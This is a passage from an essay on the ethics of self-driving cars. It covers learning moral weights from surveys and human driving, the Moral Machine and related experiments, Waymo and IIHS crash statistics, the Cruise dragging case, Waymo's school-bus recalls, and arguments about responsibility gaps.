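Geisslinger and colleagues also leave it to society to set the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. They suggest that different countries, or even individuals, might want different settings. Individual settings would bring back the problem of selfish cars that Gogoll and Müller described.

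In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) object that existing frameworks often rely on a single ethical theory, which leads to conflicting outcomes. They propose a broader method called augmented utilitarianism. Their objection applies to any manufacturer that installs one of the pure rules, as the first two rows of the table illustrate. It applies less to the ethical trajectory planner, which already mixes several principles, but the disagreement then becomes one about how to weight them.

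The role of public opinion is harder to defend. Evans and colleagues argue that self-driving cars can bring their benefits only if people accept them, so a car that followed an unpopular moral theory might do little good. But they recognise that public opinion can be biased or selfish, and they respond by balancing claims against valences. *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems*, the doctoral thesis on the theory, gives this balance as its purpose.

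Critics doubt that opinion polls have any moral authority. Hubert Etienne argues, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that adding up people's uninformed beliefs doesn't produce reasoned knowledge. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* finds that current guidelines contradict the public's view, so a car may be unable to satisfy both. In 2023, Evans and colleagues wrote that a valence should reflect things like vulnerability, fairness and liability, and warned that it must not measure how popular a group is. But nothing in their formulas enforces this, so a large enough weight will defeat any claim, whatever the reason for the weight.

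Designers could limit the damage by capping the weights, though someone would have to justify the cap. If no valence could raise or lower a person's weight by much, public opinion would affect the car's choice only in close cases. With weights between 1 and 1.25, a car that had to hit one of two people would never hit the one whose expected harm was more than 1.25 times the other's, however unpopular that person was.

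## Learning moral behaviour from human answers and human driving

Even if the weights are capped, someone has to choose their values. Instead of choosing each one by hand, developers can ask many people what a car should do, or record how people drive, and fit the software to the results. Machine ethicists call this the bottom-up approach, as opposed to writing rules from the top down. The software learns to act as if it had a duty to leave cyclists room, without anyone writing that duty down, provided the examples reflect it.

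### Forty million decisions

The largest set of answers comes from an online game that went live in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Players saw a self-driving car that was bound to kill one of two groups, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the program drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, with two testing the effect of each of sex, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and group size. The program also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

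This variation let the researchers isolate the effect of each feature. For age, they found

P(the young are spared) − P(the old are spared) = 0.49

averaged over all the other features. One group always dies, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and players must have spared the young about 75% of the time. They also strongly preferred to save people rather than pets and more lives rather than fewer. Their preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

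Among the 492,921 players who filled in a questionnaire, no group defined by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of these preferences. Countries differed more: the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere, and strongest in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence. Players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

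Three of the game's designers, working with Ritesh Noothigattu and others, proposed in 2018 that a car could use such answers to make decisions. Roughly, their software describes each option by a list of features x, such as the number and ages of the people spared, and finds the weights βᵢ that best predict player i's choices. It then averages the weights over all N players,

β̄ = (1/N) Σ βᵢ

and picks the option with the highest value of β̄ · x. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* likewise treats converting the dilemmas into comparative costs as the first step towards a model that makes such decisions. The averaged weights do much the same job as valences, except that they come from data.

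The software learns about every feature in the game and no others. Players slightly preferred saving executives to saving homeless people, so an accurate model of their answers would reproduce that preference. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features, which also excludes the players' strong preference for saving the young. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* compares the answers of 51,122 players with several moral theories, and leaves out social status, sex and fitness because none of those theories distinguishes people by them. These are three of the game's nine factors, and a model fitted to the answers would still give each of them a weight.

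The game also leaves out most of what makes driving difficult. Its cars identify every child with certainty and predict exactly who will die. Players can't choose an emergency stop in the lane, but *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that people prefer this as a default when a survey offers it. People's choices also depend on their point of view. In an experiment in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who imagined being the pedestrian, although most of those in the passenger's position still chose to sacrifice themselves.

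Awad and colleagues don't want policymakers to treat the results as the final word, partly because the players chose to take part. But they think a government that gives children no special protection should expect a backlash when a car kills one. This is a sensible use of the data, because it helps governments anticipate what they will have to explain without using the players' answers to decide whom a car should hit.

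### Driving in virtual reality

People may act differently from how they answer. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had 189 people drive a car in virtual reality and choose between two lanes with different people or hazards in them. When one adult stood in one lane and two stood in the other, only 7 of the 189 drove into the two. When the larger group had four adults, 12 drove into it, and when it had six, 7 did.

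The drivers also spared younger people. Children are shorter than adults, so the researchers added kneeling adults to check whether height explained the result. Drivers still spared children more often than kneeling adults, although they spared kneeling adults more often than standing ones.

In another part of the experiment, a single adult stood on the pavement and between two and six stood on the road. Most drivers drove onto the pavement to spare the larger group, although the researchers had expected them to be reluctant because German law punishes driving there and people on the pavement have a right to feel safe. The general rule that best fit their choices was to leave the road once the group on it reached three. When the only alternative to hitting a group was to drive off a cliff, the threshold was five, though about half the drivers chose the cliff however small the group was. Some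 said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, so they may have been comparing their own death with other people's injuries.

A simple threshold for each driver described the pavement decisions very well, since changing 2.56% of them would have made everyone perfectly consistent. An engineer could easily put such a threshold into a planner. But a car that drove onto the pavement to save three people would violate Hübner and White's protection for uninvolved people and the German commission's rule that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. The experiment shows that people often break this principle in a simulator, but it gives no reason to think they are right to do so.

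### Judging everyday driving

Most moral decisions on the road are mundane, such as whether to roll through a stop sign. Veljko Dubljević's group at North Carolina State University studies them with the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. In this model, people judge an action by the person's character and intentions, whether the action follows the rules, and how it turns out. When the group published the theory for traffic in 2023, it still had to build and test algorithms, as Shipman (2023) reported for the university.

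Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, asked 274 people with advanced philosophy degrees to rate short stories from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). In one, a parent taking a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, stops or speeds up, and arrives on time or has a minor crash. The eight combinations allowed the researchers to measure the effects of character, action and outcome separately. As expected, good character, following the rule and a safe arrival each raised the ratings.

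The philosophers' own moral theories made no detectable difference to how they weighed the components. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* quotes Dubljević concluding that the findings generalise and that the technique has tremendous potential for training AI. This was premature, because only 37 of the philosophers counted as deontologists and the study could easily have missed a difference between them and the rest.

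The group's next study, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), gave further reason for caution. The researchers showed slightly adapted versions of the same stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated videos. The table shows how much each feature raised the average rating.

| Feature of the story | Text | Video |
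|---|---|---|
| The driver is good, not bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| The driver keeps the traffic rule | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| There is no collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule higher than drivers who kept it, while those who watched the stories did the reverse. Software trained on the readers' ratings would learn that running a stop sign is mildly praiseworthy. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation, though they suggest that readers may have thought the violations trivial. The ethicists' preferred theories again made no detectable difference to their ratings. This time the groups favouring each of the three theories were about equal in size, which makes their agreement more convincing.

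In a second experiment, 146 students watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. Their personal ratings rose by 3.27 points for a good driver, 0.88 for following a rule and 0.73 for a safe outcome. The driver's character again had the largest effect, which makes it awkward to train a car this way, because a car has no character. The car also can't tell whether its passenger is kind, and it would be odd for it to give a cyclist more room because of the passenger's kindness.

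Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's goals and driving style are functional analogues of intention and character, and that developers could express good character through gentle braking or courtesy at junctions. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. They varied whether human drivers were cruel to a child or a dog, and viewers' judgments of those drivers aren't evidence about how a car should brake.

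### Relevance and weight

Gros and colleagues asked 100 people under 35 on a university campus which considerations should matter to a self-driving car. Participants rated the relevance of each consideration from 1 to 5 in critical and non-critical scenes. In one critical scene, an empty car with failed brakes approaches a cashier and a lawyer on a crossing. In the non-critical scenes, harm was unlikely. Four of the ratings differed significantly between the two kinds of scene.

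| Consideration | Critical scenes | Non-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |

Social status came last in both kinds of scene, although it had a clear effect in the Moral Machine. Gros and colleagues suspect that players used it there because the game forced them to choose. Their own participants could say that status was irrelevant. They could also propose new considerations, and they added environmental harm and energy efficiency.

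The researchers want to combine such considerations in a goal function

U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

where Aᵢ(x) is the amount of consideration i in outcome x, uᵢ says how good or bad that amount is, and wᵢ is its weight. The study supports making the weights depend on how dangerous a situation is. It can't supply the weights, however, because relevance is a different thing. In non-critical scenes, participants rated damage to the car almost as relevant as physical harm. A planner that used 3.80 and 3.91 as weights might treat a scraped door almost as seriously as a scraped cyclist, depending on how its designers measured the two. To find a weight, researchers would have to ask how much damage to the car people would accept to prevent a particular injury.

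### Dilemmas as a benchmark

Several researchers have proposed using dilemmas to test whether software that has learned from people's answers behaves morally. Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that this is a category mistake. A benchmark in machine learning consists of a data set and a way of scoring performance on it. An image classifier that labels 85% of test pictures correctly has a meaningful score because each picture has a correct label. In the Moral Machine, the "label" is whatever most players chose, so a car's score would measure how often it agrees with them rather than whether it acts well.

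LaCroix also thinks dilemmas are unsuited to the purpose because they are designed to have no right answer. Philosophers change one detail of a case at a time until people's intuitions change, and then look for a principle that explains the change. The principle explains the intuitions of people who respond in roughly that way, so someone with different intuitions hasn't failed a test. LaCroix worries that a company could nevertheless advertise its car as ethical because it scored well on a set of trolley cases.

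An anti-realist, who believes there are no objective moral facts, might reply that only social acceptance is left to measure. LaCroix accepts this but answers that researchers often present their results as measurements of ethics, not of opinion. *How does the method change what we measure?* makes the more modest claim that such experiments can show where intuitions conflict with theories and regulations, and can provide initial values for formal models, but aren't meant as a blueprint for cars.

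Geoff Keeling defends a different use of these cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argues that they are relevant even if cars hardly ever face them, because a simplified case can help people work out which features of a situation matter morally, and the resulting principles can guide decisions about ordinary risks. This is compatible with most of what LaCroix says, since both treat dilemmas as a tool for finding principles. Woollard's two journeys to hospital, for example, support a constraint against doing harm without anyone having to count how many people agree.

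LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answers goes too far. If a car has to hit either a dog or a child, the right answer is to hit the dog, and a test could fairly fail software that hit the child. A small benchmark of such obvious cases could catch serious faults, but we would learn very little from it about the cases people disagree on, which the Moral Machine made famous.

### What rare cases cost

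John Basl and Jeff Behrends argue in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong about the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that training a car for rare dilemmas can take resources from ordinary safety and even make it drive worse in general. Engineers who use machine learning choose training examples and objectives rather than writing a response to each situation, and those choices affect how the car drives everywhere.

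Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars would kill 1,000 people over some period, 2 of them in true dilemmas. Perfect training for dilemmas might save 1 of those 2. If the same effort could reduce the other 998 deaths by 1%, it would save about 10 people. Developers who care about the people their cars might kill should then put that effort into ordinary safety problems, such as detecting cyclists in the dark.

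The objection depends on a real trade-off, so it is weaker where a simple fallback such as straight-line braking has almost no downside. It also doesn't free developers from moral choices, because the objective they train for has to weigh a close pass against a delay, and this comparison comes up on every trip.

### From camera to path

A developer can also skip the questionnaires and copy driving directly. This is called imitation learning. In 2016, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a neural network that turned the picture from a front camera into a steering command. For each moment t in a recorded drive, they had an image o(t) and the human driver's command a(t). Training adjusted the network π to reduce the average of

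(π(o(t)) − a(t))²

over the recordings. A network trained only on good driving would not know how to recover from a small error, because careful drivers rarely drift towards the kerb. The team therefore added pictures from cameras mounted to the left and right, paired with commands that would steer the car back to the centre.

A car trained to minimise squared error can learn to do something that no driver did. Suppose that half the recorded drivers wait behind a cyclist in their lane and the other half cross the centre line by 1.25 m to pass him. The command with the smallest average squared error lies halfway between the two, the same bad compromise that squared penalties can produce in a planner. If the car then overtakes, it passes the cyclist at 0.875 m, although every recorded driver either waited or left him 1.5 m.

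Newer models avoid this by learning a range of likely paths and choosing one of them. They also tend to use images from several cameras and predict a path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering command. A separate controller then follows the path.

### Reasons in words

Some recent models write out a reason before they produce a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, presented in 2025, consists of a model that processes images and text, and a decoder that turns random noise into a drivable path step by step. Its training data pair recorded manoeuvres with short explanations of their causes. For the overtaking scene, an explanation might be "wait behind the cyclist because a van is approaching". Nvidia's researchers reported that the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that predicted only the path.

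Such reasons may be rationalisations, as Suryana and colleagues warned. To check whether the text and the path at least agreed, Nvidia's researchers converted each path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compared these with the text. They then rewarded the model for matches during further training, which raised consistency between the two by 37%. That is a relative gain, so the text and the path could still have disagreed fairly often.

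Agreement also doesn't show that the reason caused the manoeuvre. A model might brake because of a pattern in the image, but write that it is braking for the cyclist because similar images came with similar sentences in training. Testing for a cause requires changing or removing the text and seeing whether the path changes. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports such a test on driving models that the researchers had trained themselves. Removing the written reasoning barely changed how well the models planned, whereas removing information about the car's motion and route made them plan much worse. The researchers propose that the reasoning was a by-product of training and did not cause the plan.

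This result may not hold for Alpamayo, whose training rewards consistency. The 12% improvement suggests that the explanations affect how the model drives, though learning to write them could have just made it better at noticing cyclists. A developer could test this by keeping the same image and replacing "a van is approaching" with "the opposite lane is clear" in the explanation. If the car still waits, the explanation isn't why it waits. It would probably be safer for the explanation to have no effect here, but the company shouldn't then give it to the cyclist as the car's reason.

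The explanations can also be wrong because people or other models write them after the drive, based on the recording. If a driver squeezed past a cyclist because she was annoyed, the recording doesn't show her annoyance, and the annotator may write that she moved left to give him space. A model trained on that explanation learns to explain a bad pass as considerate.

### Copying what most drivers do

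A model that learns to drive from recordings tends to reproduce whatever is common in them, including common wrongs. Readings from the bicycle's distance sensor suggest that about one driver in ten passes too closely. A model that copied drivers' behaviour exactly would pass too closely just as often, and none of those passes would count as an error in training, because they would match what people do.

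Copying the average driver would be better than copying the whole range, since the average pass that the sensor recorded was wide enough. But averages hide the places where drivers behave worst. If most of them squeeze past on one narrow street, the typical pass there is dangerous.

Developers can delete close passes from the training data, but this requires a threshold, such as 1.5 m, and setting one means writing the duty down. They can also reward the model for leaving enough room, or add a hand-written constraint that rejects any path too close to a bicycle. The constraint is easy to change. If a country raised its minimum gap from 1.5 m to 2 m, an engineer could update the constraint the same day, while years of recordings would still show drivers following the old minimum.

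People's answers might help correct what a car learns from their driving, because many drivers who pass cyclists too closely would probably condemn the same pass if they saw a video of it. Developers could ask people to rate recorded passes and train the car to prefer the ones they approve of. The experiments on ordinary traffic suggest that raters should watch the passes rather than read about them, and the work on passengers and pedestrians suggests that the camera's position may matter too. A pass that looks wide from the car can feel very close to the cyclist, so at least some of the videos should be filmed from the bicycle's handlebars.

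## Failures on public roads and who answers for them

Engineers can write a gap of 1.5 m into the planner or train a neural network to leave one, but either way the car has to leave that gap for real cyclists on the road. Self-driving cars have now covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers, and the comparison favours the self-driving cars. However, some of their most revealing failures did not involve a crash.

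### How often self-driving cars crash

The newest figures come from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs robotaxis. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas by the end of June 2026. They were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers there would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

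| Injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The human baseline comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the 82% would fall to about 74%.

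The estimated reduction in serious crashes is uncertain because Waymo's cars were in only three, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Under Waymo's statistical method, a count of three is consistent with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the real reduction could be between 85% and 99%.

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has too few miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, shows how many a company needs. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a fleet with no deaths to be 95% confident of having a lower rate, it must drive

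n = −ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

and a single death would raise the requirement.

All these figures are the company's own. The newest outside check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, and human drivers were in 900,509. Waymo's cars had about 1.3 such crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of about 4.1.

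The result varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which average drivers would have had roughly two crashes. The San Francisco figure is harder to explain, because Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The difference is probably partly because IIHS also counted crashes that damaged only property, and because Waymo compares its cars with drivers in the busiest districts. IIHS also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and kept only 22% of the 736 it considered.

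Average drivers are an easy comparison because they include drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think Waymo's safety figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses this criticism. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

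Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because a car without passengers can't injure any. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crash reports that several operators filed with the federal government. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had someone in it, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off are down by 82% too, and airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the seat.

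Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into it, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 23. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. A driverless car that brakes abruptly would also be hit from behind more often, which would make driverless cars look better in this comparison than they should, but Jang found no sign of that in the data.

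On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on city streets in mostly mild climates. Nobody can make this comparison for other companies' cars, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and federal rules don't require the others to.

### Harm without a wrong, and a wrong without harm

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The girl got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road into the path of the Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries.

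Waymo said at the time that its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby. A driver who had slowed to 10 mph beside a line of parents' cars might not have hit her.

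Waymo's statistics count the crash as one injury crash whatever NHTSA concludes. Waymo includes every crash regardless of fault, which it says is a legal determination. This is a sensible way to measure outcomes, because it stops the company from excusing its own cars. But the total doesn't distinguish people the car wronged from people it did everything possible to avoid. It also omits violations that cause no crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus while children are getting off.

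Insurance claims are better evidence of fault, since a liability insurer normally pays only when its customer is legally responsible. But insurers also settle doubtful claims to save the cost of a trial, and a cyclist who was only frightened is unlikely to claim.

A low crash rate doesn't excuse a particular harm either. Schneier quotes a critic who points out that a drug company can't avoid the rules for clinical trials by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway. The comparison is apt because a careless trial may kill a patient who would have survived the cancer. Similarly, preventing 56 injury crashes with cyclists, as Waymo's figures suggest it did, doesn't answer a cyclist who asks why a car drove at him. Infobae reports a more practical complaint from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks that overall safety figures can serve as publicity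 that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. Official investigations of such cases show much better than the totals how an imitated duty fails.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a self-driving car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order that suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

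Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, identifies the faulty part as the collision detection subsystem, which was running in 950 vehicles. NHTSA records the recall as filed on 7 November. According to Cruise's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, the subsystem could make a car try to pull over out of traffic after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise said this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

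The rule to pull over after a crash protects people, because a car standing in a traffic lane endangers its occupants and anyone who runs into it. That evening, however, moving was the most dangerous thing the car could do. Cruise's software had classified the impact as a side collision and no longer registered a person in front of the car, so it applied the rule as if the road were clear.

Perception was part of the failure, and a human driver can also lose sight of somebody. But a driver who has just hit a pedestrian and can't see her would get out and look before moving the car, knowing that people don't vanish and that the point of pulling over is to keep people safe. The software had no equivalent of this reasoning. It needed to treat not knowing where the woman was as a reason to stay still.

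Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay put after a collision of this kind. According to *Cruise Llc*, a copy of the federal recall record, the company updated its supervised test cars first and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the driverless cars never returned and the repair had no real test. The repair is also another rule with a reason behind it, and it would be the wrong rule for a car that had stopped on a railway crossing.

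Cruise's managers committed a more familiar kind of wrong, one that can be attributed to them without a theory of machine agency. The company's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000.

### The school buses in Austin and Atlanta

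American drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, and they must wait until the bus driver switches off the lights. Children may be crossing the road, often from behind the bus, where other drivers can't see them.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus and down the road past its far side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 similar cases. In one, according to the district's letter in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car drove on moments after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while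 the pupil was still in the road.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it submitted on 10 December 2025. Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way.

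Both rules exist for good reasons. A car should get out of a bus's way so that the bus can continue its journey, but a bus with its stop sign out is staying where it is. A human driver sees this at once because she knows why the bus has stopped. The software detected the bus and, at least at first, stopped for it, so perception wasn't the main problem. The software didn't connect either rule to its purpose, so it applied the rule about obstruction when the car wasn't obstructing anything.

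Waymo changed the ranking of the rules, much as an engineer might reorder one of Censi's rulebooks. The updated software no longer puts moving out of a vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars, faster than any school could retrain that many human drivers. But the fault had spread just as efficiently, through a single software release to the whole fleet in August.

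Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused the Austin district's request to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, because it believed the update was enough.

Waymo's recall wasn't enough to stop the school bus violations. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified had happened after 17 November 2025, so in November 2026 it opened a further investigation, known as a recall query, into whether the remedy works. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it has improved their behaviour considerably and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations suggests that later changes did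 more than the recall, although a citation requires somebody to see the offence and report it.

### A question with the wrong answer

One later incident shows a different weakness more clearly than the cases before the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person whom the software can consult about a confusing scene. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

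This time the software identified the fact that mattered, and a human made the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined why the remote assistant answered as they did, but the car drove on after a one-word answer from a thousand miles away. A driver whose passenger said that the bus wasn't loading would look again before moving, because she would know how badly a mistake could hurt a child. Waymo could build in similar caution by requiring a second opinion whenever an answer would let the car pass a possible school bus, or by making the car wait until the bus left. Waiting would sometimes hold up traffic unnecessarily, but that is a minor drawback near a school.

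Six vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, five of them driven by people. The Waymo car did better than those five, since it stopped first and tried to determine whether it had to wait. But a parent could fairly object that all six passed the bus illegally.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary lift meets both conditions. But a lift that learns from its passengers' habits might one day leave an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its makers didn't write the rule it followed and couldn't have predicted it, and the lift can't be responsible either. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that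 nobody answers for some of the harm they do.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who were trying to surrender, the programmers could say they had warned the army of the weapon's limits, and the commanding officer could say he hadn't chosen the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

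The recent failures don't give much support to a parallel argument for keeping self-driving cars off the roads. The cars don't normally learn between updates, and people decide when to release each update and can test it beforehand. Waymo's engineers may not have foreseen that better predictions would make cars drive past school buses, but the company had good reason to check before each release that its cars followed the school bus rule, which every American learner driver has to know. Waymo's position resembles that of the doctor in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example who didn't read the warnings.

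The Cruise crash is a harder case because it took an unusual chain of events. Cruise estimated that a similar collision might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it. Matthias would say that nobody could be expected to predict it. But the engineers only had to foresee that a car might one day have somebody underneath it and shouldn't then drive off. They didn't have to predict a hit-and-run driver and a woman thrown into the next lane. Most of the apparent gap in responsibility disappears when we ask whether people could have foreseen the kind of danger rather than the exact sequence.

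Some gap in responsibility remains, because a network trained on millions of recordings may behave badly in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, and it would then be unfair to blame any individual engineer. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap. He argues that people who have suffered a serious harm want to find someone who deserves punishment for it, and that when a robot caused the harm, there may be no such person. After the Cruise crash, the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other managers, but the official penalties concerned what Cruise had told the authorities, and nobody was punished for the dragging itself.

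### Nyholm's supervised machines

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm replies that the argument for a gap exaggerates how independently the cars act. He accepts that a self-driving car has a kind of agency, since it pursues a goal and adapts to conditions on the road. But it drives people to a destination they chose, under the authority of people who can stop it or change how it works. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together, where the adult had the idea and directs the robbery. The adult is responsible, even though the child also acts.

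Who counts as the supervising adult depends on the car. If a driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, the driver supervises the car. A robotaxi passenger only chooses the destination. The company supervises the robotaxi by monitoring the fleet and updating its software, so Nyholm would look for responsibility there.

The recent cases support him in one way. Waymo noticed the fault in its own field data, traced it and changed all its cars, as one would expect of a supervisor. But the incident in January shows how thin supervision can be at a critical moment. The remote assistant had authority over the car, but answered only a single question about a scene in another state. Describing the assistant as the car's supervisor might unfairly place all the blame on that person. Waymo decided what the assistant would see, how the question would be worded and what the car would do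 with the answer.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven think meaningful human control has a tracing condition as well as the tracking condition that Suryana and colleagues tried to build into a planner. The tracing condition requires somebody involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. This is a useful check on claims of supervision. The assistant in Michigan may not have met the condition, and if no one at the company did, calling the fleet supervised would hide that failure.

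### Duties that stay with whoever delegates the driving

A company can be answerable for its cars without controlling their every movement. The law has long recognised duties that a person can't get rid of by giving the work to someone else. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed and she hit a car stopped at a red light. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes badly three months earlier. The driver had no way of knowing this, but the Supreme Court of California held her liable, because the duty to keep a car's brakes in order remains with the driver whoever does the repairs. She could try to recover the money from the mechanic afterwards.

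In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), the legal scholar William Widen and Koopman propose that courts treat the "computer driver" as if it owed other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be liable if the car did something that would be negligent in a person. If a car passed a school bus, for example, a victim would only have to show that a careful driver would have stayed behind it, without finding the faulty line of code or showing which engineer was careless.

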